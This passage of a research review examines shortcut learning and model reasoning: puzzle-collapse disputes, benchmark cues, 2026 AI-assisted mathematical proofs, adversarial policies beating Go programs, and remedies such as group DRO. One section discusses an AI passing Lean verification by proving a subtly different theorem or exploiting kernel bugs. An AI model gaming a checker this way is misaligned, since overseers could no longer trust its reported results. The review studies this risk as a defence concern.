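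An irrelevant detail can also affect a model without changing its answer. For *Confidence Without Cause*, Mishra, Sharma and Kumar (2026) wrote physics problems in sets of four that differed in a single detail, and used algebra software to prove that the detail could not affect the answer. One problem asks for the kinetic energy of a 2 kg object moving at 6 metres per second, and also mentions the floor area of the laboratory. Qwen2.5-7B, a small open model, correctly answered 36 joules whatever the floor area. But the probability it gave to that answer was almost three times as high with a floor area of 10 square metres as with 80.

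The researchers counted a set as sensitive if the probability of the right answer fell by a factor of about 1.65 or more. Qwen was sensitive on 50.0% of 140 sets and Llama 3.1 8B on 22.9%. The effect was largest when the irrelevant number was close to the answer. On 20 strongly affected sets, disabling four small components in one of Qwen's layers removed the effect, so a narrow mechanism seems to have caused it in those cases. This is good evidence that a model can be right and still respond to something irrelevant, but both models are small and old.

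### The dispute over "The Illusion of Thinking"

In June 2025, *The Illusion of Thinking*, a paper by researchers at Apple (Shojaee, Mirzadeh and colleagues, 2025), started a much-publicised dispute about reasoning models. It used four puzzles that can be made larger without changing the rules. In the Tower of Hanoi, the player moves a stack of *n* disks from one peg to another, one disk at a time, never putting a larger disk on a smaller one. The shortest solution takes 2<sup>*n*</sup> − 1 moves, or 31 for five disks and 1,023 for ten. In River Crossing, actors and their agents share a small boat, and no actor may be with someone else's agent unless their own agent is there too. The other two puzzles involve jumping checkers and stacks of blocks.

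The researchers compared reasoning models, such as DeepSeek-R1 and Claude 3.7 Sonnet with its "thinking" mode on, with ordinary versions of the same models. The ordinary versions did as well or better on the smallest puzzles. The reasoning models did better on medium-sized ones, and both scored close to zero on large ones. As the puzzles grew, the reasoning models at first wrote more reasoning, but they began to write less near the size at which their accuracy collapsed, although they were well below their output limit. Giving them the algorithm for the Tower of Hanoi made almost no difference.

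*Comment on The Illusion of Thinking* (2025), which Claude Opus mostly wrote, according to its acknowledgments, replied that these results do not reveal a fundamental limit on reasoning. It argued that the models had some awareness of how much they could write, that the automatic scoring did not account for some puzzles being impossible, and that a solution's length is a poor measure of its difficulty.

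The objection about impossible puzzles was correct. With six or more pairs, River Crossing needs a boat for four people, and the researchers had provided one for three. In a revised version of their paper, they dropped those puzzles, along with Tower of Hanoi puzzles of more than 12 disks. Even a 12-disk solution may not fit within the 64,000-token limit. The shortest one has 4,095 moves, and the researchers told the models to give the complete list in both the reasoning and the final answer. If each move takes ten tokens, the two lists come to about 82,000 tokens.

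But the models also failed on much smaller puzzles. Their accuracy began to collapse at seven or eight disks. With eight disks, the solution takes 255 moves, and the first wrong move typically came around move 40. Most models also failed at River Crossing with three pairs, which takes only 11 moves. Length limits cannot explain these failures, which are the part of the paper that held up best against criticism.

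A more subtle objection is that small errors add up. A model that gets each move right 99% of the time will complete 31 moves without a mistake in 73% of attempts, but 255 moves in only 8%. Its accuracy would collapse even though it was reasoning equally well at every step. Shojaee and colleagues tried to rule out a similar explanation by making DeepSeek-R1 always choose its most likely next token, but its accuracy still collapsed. This shows that random sampling was not the cause, but a model can make mistakes without it.

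Their other results are better evidence that slips over a longer series of moves don't fully explain the failures on larger puzzles. Claude 3.7 Sonnet was nearly perfect with five disks. If it got 24 of its 25 attempts right, it made about one mistake in 760 moves. At that rate it should have solved about 71% of the eight-disk puzzles, but it solved almost none. It also sometimes failed earlier in a larger puzzle, before move 50 with 12 disks but after move 100 with ten.

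Models may fail on some puzzles partly because the puzzles are unfamiliar. Claude could write 31 correct moves for the Tower of Hanoi but not the 11 needed for River Crossing, and the researchers suggest that larger River Crossing puzzles are rare on the web. However, River Crossing also has more options at each step, which could be another reason Claude failed.

The two sides also disagree about what the puzzles should measure. A few lines of code solve the Tower of Hanoi for any number of disks, and a model that can write them knows the method in one sense, even if it makes mistakes when listing the 1,023 moves for ten disks. *Comment on The Illusion of Thinking* therefore recommends accepting other forms of solution. Shojaee and colleagues answer that the models have probably seen such programs in training, and that a teacher who asks for an integral worked by hand does not want a computer's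 output. Both points are reasonable, because writing the program and carrying out its steps are different skills.

The paper is evidence that models from early 2025 often could not carry out a long, exact procedure in text. It does not show that reasoning models in general have reached a barrier, and newer models have solved open mathematical problems, as the next section discusses.

Chengshuai Zhao and colleagues reached a conclusion similar to Apple's in another 2025 study. They trained very small models from scratch to transform strings of letters step by step, so they knew exactly what the models had seen. The models did well on familiar combinations of steps but failed when the combination, the length or the format was new. Sometimes the models wrote plausible steps that led to a wrong answer. A little further training on the new cases largely fixed the problem. These results show that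 a model can write out steps without having learned a general method. But large models learn from far more varied examples, and they may need that variety to learn a general method.

### Causal questions with predictable answers

Testers can also try to avoid familiar problems by having a program generate new ones. One such program, CLADDER, released in 2023, generates yes/no questions about cause and effect. In October 2026, Clarke, Karn and colleagues used it to make 9,866 new questions for *Evaluating Causal Reasoning in LLMs*. GPT-5.5 with reasoning got 94.7% right. It could not have memorised these questions, but it might have learned patterns in CLADDER's questions from the many already online.

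CLADDER builds its questions from templates. A typical question describes which things affect which, gives the probability of an outcome with and without a possible cause, and asks whether the cause makes the outcome more likely. Comparing those two probabilities nearly always gives the right answer. A simple classifier that used features such as this comparison and the presence of certain words was right 87% of the time.

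The researchers then removed the description of what affects what, along with other background. A formal causal calculation needs this information, but five leading models lost only 0.6 to 4.2 points. When the researchers removed the probabilities, which made the answer impossible to calculate, the models still scored 11 to 21 points above chance. GPT-5.2 was also very sensitive to small changes in some questions. Deleting "hard" from "hard-working" in one question lowered its accuracy over 100 attempts from 100% to about zero.

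Clarke and colleagues consider it most likely that the models learned superficial patterns from published CLADDER questions. Their results show that a model could score well this way, so a high score is weak evidence of causal reasoning. It is less clear whether the models did score well this way. As with the hypothesis-only tests, a model that can guess the answer without part of the question may still use that part when it is there.

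The results for individual types of question also fit the explanation poorly. In one type, the wording alone determines the answer, and the classifier scored 100%. A model that had learned CLADDER's patterns should have scored highest on these questions, but with reasoning turned on, GPT-5.2 scored 58.6% and GPT-5.6 Sol 69.7%. In another type, the classifier's cues were useless and it scored 48.6%, no better than guessing. GPT-5.5 with reasoning scored 94.0% on those questions, so it must have used something other than the shortcuts the classifier found.

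Clarke and colleagues also gave the models questions from another benchmark, CounterBench, and asked for one-word answers. All the GPT models, including those that reasoned first, scored about 50%, which is chance. The simple classifier scored 79.1%. The researchers take this as evidence that success on CLADDER does not carry over to other causal questions.

But a score at chance does not always show that a model lacks a skill. *CounterBench* (2025) reports that DeepSeek-V3 averaged 49.3% in one set-up and 91.8% when a fixed procedure guided it through the inferences one event at a time. The procedure clearly helped, but it does not explain the whole gain, because GPT-3.5 rose only from 49.6% to 58.9% with the same help. DeepSeek-V3 could apparently make the individual inferences but did not organise them without guidance.

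### Puzzles that each have a new rule

Another approach is to give every problem its own rule, as the software engineer François Chollet did when he designed the Abstraction and Reasoning Corpus, now called ARC-AGI-1, in 2019. Each puzzle shows a few pairs of coloured grids, before and after some change, such as filling in enclosed shapes or completing a symmetrical pattern. The solver has to infer the change and apply it to a new grid. The puzzles need only basic ideas such as objects, counting and symmetry, so memorised facts are of little use.

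Ordinary language models did badly on the ARC-AGI puzzles. GPT-4o scored about 5% in 2024. That December, a preview of OpenAI's reasoning model o3 scored 76%, and 88% with far more computation. On ARC-AGI-2, a harder version from March 2025, o3 scored about 3%, although people could still solve the puzzles. In February 2026, Google reported that Gemini 3 Deep Think scored 85% on ARC-AGI-2.

The drop between versions shows that o3 succeeded on the first test without a general ability to find new rules. Scores on the second test later rose, so o3's low score there was not a permanent limit. Neither score purely measures how models handle novelty, because developers can train them on similar puzzles. A model may then face a new rule in a familiar kind of puzzle, as with the questions from CLADDER.

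### One result, two readings

Researchers sometimes agree that accuracy drops but disagree about what the drop means, as with letter-string analogies. If "abcd" changes to "abce", then "ijkl" should change to "ijkm", because the last letter moves one place along the alphabet. Taylor Webb and colleagues reported in 2023 that GPT-3 solved such problems about as well as university students, or better.

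Martha Lewis and Melanie Mitchell then repeated the test with shuffled alphabets. Suppose the alphabet begins m, t, e, r, a, k. If "mter" changes to "mtea", then "tera" should change to "terk". People still did well with the new alphabets, but GPT models did much worse. Lewis and Mitchell concluded that the models' ability to draw analogies was less general than people's and depended on familiar material.

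Webb and colleagues replied that the shuffled version also requires the solver to find each letter's position in an unfamiliar list, and language models of the time were bad at counting through lists. They reported that a version of GPT-4 did about as well as people when it could write and run code, which let it look up the positions reliably. On their reading, the model understood the analogy but could not keep track of the letters.

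The drop in accuracy fits both readings. The result with code supports Webb and colleagues, because the program only looked up positions and the model still had to find the relation. But people needed no such help, so Lewis and Mitchell were right that the models' skill was more fragile. To choose between such readings, researchers have to separately measure the extra skill an unfamiliar problem requires, as Wu and colleagues did by asking which number comes next. Even that may not be enough, because finding one letter's successor is easier than finding several in the middle of another problem.

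### People and unfamiliar content

This is again the difference between competence and performance. Chaz Firestone argued in 2020 that comparisons between people and machines often overlook it by testing the two under different constraints. A fair comparison would give both the same limits, or allow each the help it needs to show what it can do. Wu and colleagues suggest that people might also do worse in base 9 if they had to answer quickly, but could get the sums right with enough time. They did not test this on people.

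People reason worse about some unfamiliar content. In an experiment by the psychologist Peter Wason, four cards show A, K, 4 and 7, and each has a letter on one side and a number on the other. Participants have to say which cards they need to turn over to test the rule "if a card has a vowel on one side, it has an even number on the other". The answer is A and 7, because only a vowel paired with an odd number would break the rule. Most people get this wrong, and many choose A and 4. But if the rule is that anyone drinking beer must be over 18, and the cards show beer, cola, 25 and 16, most people correctly choose beer and 16, even though the logic is the same.

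Andrew Lampinen and colleagues reported in 2024 that language models, like people, reason more accurately when the content is realistic and when the logical conclusion is also believable. Song and colleagues use this finding in their survey to separate failures that resemble human biases from those that people mostly avoid. One failure of the second kind is that earlier information in a prompt interferes with recall of later updates much more in models than in people.

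Irrelevant numbers mislead people as well. When teachers asked children how old the captain was on a ship carrying 26 sheep and 10 goats, many answered 36. So a drop in accuracy on altered problems does not show that a model only recites, unless we would conclude the same about people who make such mistakes. The size of the drop still matters, because a person who knew where the swapped knights and bishops stood, and had time to think, would probably do better than 53.6% at judging four chess moves.

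Some models also did much better when given time to think. McCoy and colleagues asked GPT-4 to form a word from the second letter of each word in a list, a rare task, and it succeeded 3% of the time. With first letters, a much more common task, it succeeded 76% of the time. They later gave both tasks to the reasoning model o1-preview, which scored 99.9% with second letters and 100% with first letters. It still used far more tokens for the second letters.

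## How can models with these faults solve open problems in mathematics?

In 2026, AI systems solved several problems that mathematicians had failed to solve for decades. These models are newer than most discussed so far, but they have some of the same faults. In November, OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra supplied the main ideas for a long-sought algorithm. That month, when it failed to give the right answer to a factual question, it gave a false one 59% of the time.

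### The results of 2026

The Navier–Stokes equations describe how fluids move. In 2000, the Clay Mathematics Institute offered a million dollars to anyone who could settle whether a flow that starts out smooth always stays smooth. OpenAI's *On the Navier–Stokes Millennium Prize Problem* (2026) answered the question in September by showing that a fluid at rest, under a smooth outside force, can develop a vortex that narrows and spins faster until its speed exceeds every limit in a finite time. About 10,000 agents running an unreleased model found the proof in 88 hours. In November, the mathematicians Levent Alpöge and Tristan Buckmaster announced a stronger solution than OpenAI's, as Williams (2026) reports in *An Anthropic mathematician just solved math’s most famous problem*.

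The Riemann hypothesis, which dates from 1859, concerns how regularly prime numbers occur. If each number *x* had a 1/ln *x* chance of being prime, there would be about 78,628 primes up to a million. There are 78,498, a difference of 130. The hypothesis implies that for primes up to *n*, this difference never grows much faster than √*n*, which is 1,000 here. Earlier in 2026, an Anthropic employee had asked Claude to attempt a proof. Claude failed, but it improved a related result. Mathematicians had proved that at least 41.6% of the zeros of a certain function lie where the hypothesis places them, and Claude raised that figure to 67.2%. Quanta Magazine's *AI Proved the Quasi-Riemann Hypothesis. What Happens Now?* (2026) discusses an AI proof of a weaker version, which appeared in October. On 20 November, Alpöge, who works at Anthropic, released a proof of the full hypothesis that he had developed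 with Claude.

The human contribution differed from case to case:

| Result | What the AI did | What people did | Who or what checked it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Navier–Stokes (September) | Found the proof | Chose the problem, assigned versions of it, passed ideas between groups of agents | Lean |
| 3SUM and all-pairs shortest paths (October) | Discovered the algorithm | Simplified, strengthened and extended it | Lean and the authors |
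| Riemann hypothesis (November) | Developed the proof with Alpöge | Guided the work for months | Lean, with several independent checkers |
| Minimum spanning trees (November) | Generated the main ideas | Verified, simplified and clarified them | The authors |

A minimum spanning tree is the set of links with the lowest total weight that connects every point in a network. Sanjeev Khanna, Aaron Putterman and Junkai Song found a way to compute it without randomness in time proportional to the size of the network. The computer scientist Scott Aaronson (2026), in *I’ve been drinking wine in my kitchen*, quotes them as saying that AI generated the main ideas "with minimal human intellectual intervention".

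### The idea behind the 3SUM algorithm

The 3SUM problem is to determine whether any three numbers in a list add up to zero. A list of 1,000 numbers has about 166 million triples, but the textbook method doesn't try them all. It sorts the list and then, for each number, looks for two others by moving one marker up from the bottom and another down from the top. This takes roughly *n*² steps for *n* numbers, or a million for 1,000. The best method for all-pairs shortest paths (APSP), the problem of finding the shortest route between every two points in a network, took roughly *n*³ steps for *n* points.

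Many researchers believed the conjectures that no method could lower these exponents. A note reprinted in Computational Complexity's *3SUM and APSP and ETH, Oh My!* (2026), written two years earlier, calls both conjectures widely believed. *Truly Subquadratic 3SUM and Truly Subcubic APSP* (Alman and Vassilevska Williams, 2026) refutes them with an algorithm that Claude discovered, which lowers the exponents to 1.9992 and 2.9995. For a billion numbers, the new 3SUM exponent alone would save less than 2% of the steps, and the algorithm has enormous fixed overhead, so the result matters for theory but not for practice.

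Other researchers had already shown how to convert both problems into one about matrices, which are rectangular tables of numbers. Multiplying a matrix with *N* rows and *D* columns by one with *D* rows and *N* columns gives a matrix with *N*² entries. The task is to compute only *N*²/√*D* of them, called the wanted entries. Each entry takes about *D* multiplications, so computing the wanted ones individually takes about *N*²√*D*. The fast methods for multiplying whole matrices take slightly more than *N*² operations, and they can't take fewer than *N*² because they write out every entry.

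Fast methods repeat a small trick. In 1969, Volker Strassen found a way to multiply two 2 × 2 tables with seven multiplications instead of eight. A larger table can be treated as a 2 × 2 arrangement of blocks, and the trick works again inside each block, so multiplying two 4 × 4 tables takes 49 multiplications instead of 64. The calculation branches like a tree, with the multiplications at the ends, which are called leaves. Claude's algorithm modifies a 1982 method of this kind to skip every branch that leads only to unwanted entries.

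Alman and Vassilevska Williams explain why this helps, even though each entry depends on many leaves and a sparse selection might have needed nearly all of them. In this method, each entry has one leaf that no other entry needs, but shares all its other leaves with many entries. The wanted entries together need only about *N*²/*D*<sup>1/18</sup> leaves. A refined version takes about *N*²/*D*<sup>0.063</sup> operations. If *D* is 10,000 and fixed costs are ignored, that is 0.56*N*², compared with 100*N*² for computing the wanted entries individually. This bound holds only if *N* is at least *D*<sup>18</sup>, or 10<sup>72</sup> in this example, which is another reason the algorithm has no immediate use.

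The training data could have contained the 1982 method and the conversions, but it almost certainly did not contain the algorithm itself, because publishing it would have refuted two well-known hypotheses. Most text about 3SUM stated that no such algorithm existed. GPT-4 had decoded ciphers better when the answer was a likely sentence, but here experts had considered the right answer very unlikely.

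However, the idea was close to earlier ones. Alman and Vassilevska Williams had tried similar approaches with other matrix methods, without success. Claude found a method for which skipping branches works and proved that it does. As Bender has pointed out, even very simple language models produce new combinations of familiar pieces, but a random combination of published results is almost never a valid proof. By 17 November, *3SUM Made Simpler (Without Matrix Multiplication)* (Chan, Itakura and colleagues, 2026) had presented a different algorithm for whole numbers that takes about five pages to explain.

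Some overlap with earlier work is harder to rule out for Navier–Stokes. According to Scientific American, Buckmaster and Alpöge had spent about a year developing an approach by two other mathematicians, Córdoba and Martínez-Zoroa. OpenAI started its project after hearing a rumour that turned out to be about Buckmaster and Alpöge's work. It says that neither its researchers nor its agents saw that work before its release, and that the proofs differ significantly. It thinks it unlikely, but can't rule out, that anonymised data from the pair's use of OpenAI products helped improve its models.

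### Many attempts and a checker

A model that is usually wrong can still be useful if something reliably rejects its wrong answers. If each attempt succeeds with probability *p*, and the attempts are independent, the chance that at least one of *k* attempts succeeds is

1 − (1 − *p*)<sup>*k*</sup>

For *p* = 1/1,000 and *k* = 10,000, this is 0.99995. Without a checker, the same 10,000 attempts would produce about ten right answers and 9,990 wrong ones, with nothing to tell them apart. The result depends heavily on *p*:

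| Chance that one attempt succeeds | Chance that at least one of 10,000 succeeds |
|---|---|
| 1 in 1,000 | 99.995% |
| 1 in 10,000 | 63% |
| 1 in 1,000,000 | 1% |
| 0 | 0% |

Checking helps even more when it can be done partway through a proof. Suppose a proof has 20 steps and a model gets each one right half the time. It will get the whole proof right about once in a million attempts. If a checker tests each step before the model continues, the model needs two tries per step on average, or 40 in total. With such a checker, the small errors that may have ruined long Tower of Hanoi solutions would not accumulate. The Brief's *AI finally solves some math problems mathematicians couldn't* (2026) describes a system in which a language model proposes proof strategies and Lean checks each step. The system solved nine open problems posed by the mathematician Paul Erdős.

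Another way to check a model's output is to score it. AlphaEvolve, a Google DeepMind system, uses language models to write and revise programs, then runs the programs and keeps those that score best. Mathematicians tried it on 67 problems. According to Quanta Magazine's *The AI Revolution in Math Has Arrived* (2026), it slightly improved on the best known solution to 23 of them, matched it on 36 and fell short on the rest.

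Attempts by copies of one model are not really independent, because the copies share blind spots. If the model never considers the right approach, 10,000 copies may fail in the same way. For the Navier–Stokes problem, OpenAI asked some groups of agents to prove that flows stay smooth and others to disprove it, and encouraged them to try different approaches. It later collected the most useful insights from each group and passed them to the others. The agents sent 2.7 million messages and wrote about 130 billion tokens. The formula describes only part of what happened, because the agents also built on one another's partial results.

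### How far the checker can be trusted

The calculation above assumes a perfect checker. Suppose instead that the checker accepts one wrong proof in 10,000. If one attempt in 1,000 is right, 10,000 attempts produce about ten right proofs and one wrong proof that passes. If only one attempt in a million is right, 10,000 attempts still produce about one wrong proof that passes, but an average of only 0.01 right proofs, so about 99% of accepted proofs are wrong. Harder problems therefore need more reliable checkers, because fewer attempts at them are right.

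A proof in Lean spells out every step, and a small program, the kernel, tests whether each one follows from the axioms and earlier results. Alpöge's proof of the Riemann hypothesis had about 17 million lines, far too many to read. The day after its release, the Lean and Mathlib communities' *Lean verification of the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026) certified it after four checks. The formal statement was the one experts had already vetted for Mathlib, Lean's shared library. Dozens of people processed the code without errors. Two separate tools confirmed that the code proved exactly that statement, and several independent checkers accepted the proof.

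These precautions address a kind of shortcut. A system could pass the check by proving a subtly different theorem or exploiting a bug in the kernel, just as an image classifier can score well by detecting a hospital's metal token. Aaronson writes in *The stochastic parrots have apparently proved the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026) that a sufficiently motivated AI could almost certainly use Lean's remaining flaws to prove something false, but that he saw no sign of this. He also noted that several AI results without Lean certificates had needed retraction, but no results with certificates had. The Lean developer Joachim Breitner likewise writes in *Riemann con leche* (2026) that he had not seen an AI agent try to exploit a bug in Lean unless someone had asked it to. But because AI had become very good at finding such bugs, he wrote a checker that comes with a proof of its own correctness, and it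 was one of those used on the Riemann proof.

### What search cannot supply

The bottom row of the table of probabilities shows the limit of this explanation. A checker can only select good attempts, so the model has to produce them. Blind guessing has almost no chance of doing so, because even a proof of only 100 symbols from an alphabet of 50 is one of about 10<sup>170</sup> possible strings. To find a proof with 10,000 agents, or even ten million, a model has to make promising attempts far more often than chance would, and that takes mathematical ability, whatever mechanism provides it.

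Nobody can calculate how capable the models are from their published successes, because developers choose which successes to announce. OpenAI set agents to work on every open Millennium Prize problem, but the September release included a solution to only one. OpenAI moved agents away from the others when Navier–Stokes looked promising, so the missing solutions don't quite amount to failures. Selection is a weaker objection to the Riemann proof. Mowshowitz (2026), in *Claude and Levent Alpöge Prove the Riemann Hypothesis*, quotes Eliezer Yudkowsky, a long-standing critic of AI development, as saying that one could reasonably have asked whether the famous problems AI was solving just happened to suit it. But people had named the Riemann hypothesis in advance, more often than any other problem, as a warning sign of dangerously capable AI.

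Some of the ability came from people. In *Levent Alpöge has solved the Riemann Hypothesis with the help of Claude*, the cognitive scientist Gary Marcus (2026) argues that Claude could not have proved the hypothesis alone, because Alpöge guided it for months. *After the heroes* (McBurnett, 2026) quotes Alpöge as saying that "Claude far outpaced me near the finish line". Marcus's objection applies less well to other results. In a Quanta Magazine piece summarised in *A claimed proof of the Riemann Hypothesis, checked in Lean* (Torres, 2026), Konstantin Kakaes contrasts Alpöge's method with OpenAI's release in October of more than 370 results, most of which came from a single prompt.

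One of those results was a proof of the Unique Games Conjecture, which concerns problems that are hard to solve even approximately. The complexity theorist Dana Moshkovitz had worked towards a proof for most of her career. Aaronson, her husband, published her first impressions in *The Mathocalypse* (2026). She wrote that the paper was so badly written that she could not read it without AI help, and that its citations were often irrelevant. But she also wrote that the same paper introduced a "completely new bizarre code", a way to encode information with built-in redundancy.

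The Riemann proof explained even less at first. Romero (2026) reports in *AI Just Cracked the Hardest Problem in Mathematics. It Will Change Everything* that an attempt to write it out in ordinary language ran to more than 250,000 pages, which Alpöge called an "unreadable travesty of slop". In *AI's Riemann "proof" is an empty triumph*, the philosophers De Toffoli and Duede argue that a proof should give people insight and that AI proofs of this kind do not.

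That argument is about what people gain, and it does not settle what the model understood. A mathematician may also understand a proof but explain it badly. Some of the AI proofs are not obscure, either. Human experts have worked through the October proof of the weaker Riemann result, and the 3SUM algorithm has a readable explanation. *AI #196* (Mowshowitz, 2026) reports that Anthropic has since used Claude to shorten the Riemann proof from 17.4 million lines to 76,000. The original length is therefore a poor measure of how complicated the underlying argument is.

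### Work without a checker

Results are weaker where nobody can check an answer mechanically. For *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?* (2026), the research group Epoch AI tested six recent models on tasks from its own work and graded the results by hand. No model met the standard Epoch expects of its employees on any task. GPT-6.2 Astra averaged 65% and Claude Fable 5.2 averaged 82%, although the two scored about the same on Epoch's index of standard benchmarks. On research tasks, the models reused existing ideas, relied on their first attempts and had trouble picking out the key findings.

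The models also preferred their own output to better human work. This limits search, because a model that can't recognise the better of two reports gains little from writing a thousand. Sayash Kapoor, Rishi Bommasani and Arvind Narayanan describe a "growing chasm" between performance on verifiable and open-ended tasks in *The missing quadrant in responses to AI* (2026).

Training probably contributes to the difference. When a program can mark answers, developers can reward a model for millions of correct solutions, which raises *p* itself. Yudkowsky therefore expects the methods behind the Riemann proof to extend to anything that can definitely be tested. Epoch's test is limited evidence because it covers only one organisation's tasks and its graders' standards. A score of 82% is also not a collapse in performance, and two Claude models matched a contractor at analysing a data centre.

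### How amateurs can beat superhuman Go programs

A system can be highly skilled and still have gross blind spots, as in the board game Go. In *Adversarial Policies Beat Superhuman Go AIs* (2023), Tony Wang, Adam Gleave and colleagues trained a program to defeat KataGo, which plays better than any human. Their program won more than 97% of its games against KataGo, even though it played badly enough to lose to human amateurs.

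The attacking program usually let KataGo form a ring of stones around one of the attacker's groups, then surrounded the ring from outside. A surrounded group with nowhere to expand can be captured, and an ordinary player would see the danger. KataGo typically did not react until it was too late to save the ring. The same tactic worked against other strong programs, and a human expert learned to win with it without a computer's help.

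KataGo had learned mainly by playing against itself, and such rings were probably rare in those games. Its way of judging groups was a shortcut because it worked in nearly every normal game but failed when an opponent changed the conditions. In *Can Go AIs be adversarially robust?* (2024), Tom Tseng and colleagues tested three defences: training on positions with such rings, repeated rounds of attack and retraining, and a different network design. Some stopped known attacks, but newly trained opponents beat all three, mostly with new versions of the same trick.

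KataGo also searches through many continuations before it moves, so search alone does not remove a blind spot. It evaluates the positions it reaches with the same network that suggests the moves, and if that network rates the ring as safe, searching further ahead often doesn't correct the error. Lean checks a proof without relying on the model that wrote it, so the kind of blind spot that loses a game of Go only wastes an attempt at a proof.

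### Two readings of the results

These results can be read as refuting the strong claim that such models cannot understand. They are good evidence against it if the claim means that models can only repeat or loosely rearrange what they have read. Nobody had a 3SUM algorithm with an exponent below 2 for Claude to repeat, and no superficial cue in the question could have revealed one. The evidence is weaker if understanding requires answers that stay right when details change, because one success after many attempts is little evidence of consistency. The results have almost no bearing on understanding in the semantic sense, because Lean checks symbols against rules, and a proof passes whether or not its author connects the symbols to anything.

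The other reading, that the models are strong only where something else can check their answers, has some support but is overstated. Epoch's findings and the retracted results without certificates support it, as do the Go defeats, where the program had to rely on its own evaluations. But checking doesn't account for where the new code in the Unique Games proof came from, and Khanna and his co-authors verified the spanning-tree ideas by reading them, as mathematicians do with one another's work.

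The two readings differ mainly over how much of the success is due to the model rather than the filter. Developers could help settle this by publishing how often a model's first, unchecked proof of a new theorem is correct. OpenAI reported how many agents, messages and tokens were used for its Navier–Stokes proof, but not how many wrong proofs the agents discarded.

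## What reduces reliance on shortcuts, and what does it cost?

If every cow in a dataset stands on grass and every camel on sand, the photographs and labels provide no basis for choosing between background and shape, as with the stars and moons. A network may favour shape, but only because of a built-in bias, and on another task the same bias could favour the shortcut.

Every remedy for shortcuts adds information that the original dataset lacks. Adversarial training, for example, adds the fact that tiny changes to the pixels do not change the right answer. Other remedies add labels for exceptions to the shortcut, records of where each example came from, more varied data or feedback on results.

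### Labelling the exceptions

Sagawa and colleagues used the four groups in Waterbirds for training as well as testing. Their method, group distributionally robust optimisation (group DRO), minimises the loss of the worst group instead of the average loss:

min<sub>*f*</sub> max<sub>*g*</sub> (1/*n<sub>g</sub>*) Σ<sub>*i* in *g*</sub> ℓ(*f*(*x<sub>i</sub>*), *y<sub>i</sub>*)

Here *g* is a group and *n<sub>g</sub>* is the number of examples in it. The training program keeps a weight for each group and raises it when the group's loss is high, so that examples from that group have more effect on the model.

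In the first cow and camel example, group DRO would select the shape rule, which is right 90% of the time in every group, over the background rule, which gets every cow on sand wrong. Average accuracy would fall from 95% to 90%, so a developer who was sure that all future photographs would come from the same source would do better to keep the shortcut.

Group DRO alone did not reliably help large networks. With ordinary training, a large network fits nearly every training example, including the exceptions, so the loss is close to zero in every group and group DRO has little left to improve. The researchers had to stop the network from memorising the exceptions, by strongly penalising large weights or ending training early. With a strong penalty, worst-group accuracy on Waterbirds was 84.6% for group DRO and 21.3% for ordinary training. After a wider search of training settings, worst-group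 accuracy was 91.4% for group DRO and 63.7% for ordinary training, while average accuracy fell from 97.0% to 93.5%.

### Retraining the last layer

A cheaper method changes only the end of the network. The earlier layers turn a picture into a list of features, and the last layer gives each feature a weight and adds them up. Kirichenko, Izmailov and Wilson (2022), in *Last Layer Re-Training is Sufficient for Robustness to Spurious Correlations*, trained networks in the ordinary way, discarded the last layer and trained a new one on a small dataset with equal numbers from each group. They compared the results with published figures for group DRO. Each cell gives worst-group accuracy, followed by average accuracy in brackets:

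| Task and misleading cue | Ordinary training | Group DRO | New last layer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Type of bird; background | 74.9% (98.1%) | 91.4% (93.5%) | 92.9% (94.2%) |
| Blond hair in celebrity photographs; gender | 46.9% (95.3%) | 88.9% (92.9%) | 88.3% (91.3%) |
| MNLI sentence pairs; words such as "never" | 65.9% (82.8%) | 77.7% (81.4%) | 74.7% (82.1%) |
| Toxic online comments; mention of a social group | 55.6% (92.1%) | 69.9% (88.9%) | 70.1% (87.2%) |

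A new last layer can only reweight features that the network already computes, so these networks must have learned useful core features and given them too little weight. Kirichenko and colleagues checked this by replacing the backgrounds in the bird pictures with plain grey. A network trained on pictures in which the background always matched the bird got 38.4% of the worst group right with normal backgrounds and 94% with grey ones.

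This network had first trained on ImageNet and may have learned to recognise birds there. The researchers therefore trained other networks from scratch on pictures with a simple digit in the top half and a harder image in the bottom half. When the two always agreed in training, the networks relied on the digit and got 0% of the worst group right. With a new last layer, they could still classify the bottom image accurately in two of three versions of the task, but not in the version where it was a photograph of a car or truck. Shah and colleagues' networks did not use better cues in their answers, but a network can apparently compute a cue without using it to answer.

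Retraining the last layer has less effect on texture bias. It raised an ImageNet network's share of shape-based choices to only 34.0%, much lower than the share reached by training the whole network on pictures with randomised textures.

### How well group labels work in practice

Some later studies reported that retraining the last layer helped even when the extra data had no group labels. Hill, LaBonte and colleagues (2025), in *On the Unreasonable Effectiveness of Last-layer Retraining*, found that most of this gain came from a better balance of groups in the extra data. When the balance was the same as in the training data, retraining the last layer was no better than ordinary training. Two methods that seemed to work without group labels balanced the groups indirectly. One of them gives more weight to examples that the first model gets wrong, which are often the exceptions.

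Balanced data can be scarce. The smallest group in Waterbirds has so few training pictures that a balanced subset has only 224 in total. In *Reproducibility study on how to find Spurious Correlations, Shortcut Learning, Clever Hans* (2026), Delzer and Bender tested both methods with little data and very strong spurious correlations, a combination they think is typical of medicine. They found that people often cannot label the groups by hand. The program that sorts pixel maps into groups, which had exposed the blue-border shortcut for aeroplanes, struggled when the exceptions were very rare. The validation data, which is used to choose settings, also contained too few exceptions to show reliably which settings worked.

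Neither group DRO nor a balanced last layer can work when the data contain no exceptions to the shortcut. Delzer and Bender got the most consistent results from a method that creates such exceptions. Software changes a picture just enough to change the model's answer, and a teacher checks whether the right answer has changed too. If the software only moved a cow from grass to sand, the new picture joins the training set with the label "cow". The teacher supplies the information missing from the data, and in these experiments it was another model that did not rely on the shortcut. A developer would not normally have such a model, so a person would have to check the pictures. Sidney Bender helped develop the method, so an independent test would be useful.

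Group labels also protect only against the cues they record. *Mitigating Spurious Correlation via Distributionally Robust Learning with Hierarchical Ambiguity Sets* reports that most existing methods lost considerable worst-group accuracy on Waterbirds when the mix of species within the smallest group changed. *Is Last Layer Re-Training Truly Sufficient for Robustness to Spurious Correlations?* (Le, Schlötterer and Seifert, 2023) found that, on medical data, retraining the last layer could improve accuracy on the worst group but left the model susceptible to spurious correlations. Methods that train without group labels usually still need some to choose the final model, as did all the methods compared in *Spurious Correlation-Aware Embedding Regularization for Worst-Group Robustness* (2025).

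### Comparing several environments

Developers often know where their data came from even if they do not know which cue is misleading. In *Invariant Risk Minimization*, Arjovsky, Bottou and colleagues (2019) proposed using this information, because a cue whose reliability varies from source to source is probably spurious. They argue that shuffling all the data together discards this information.

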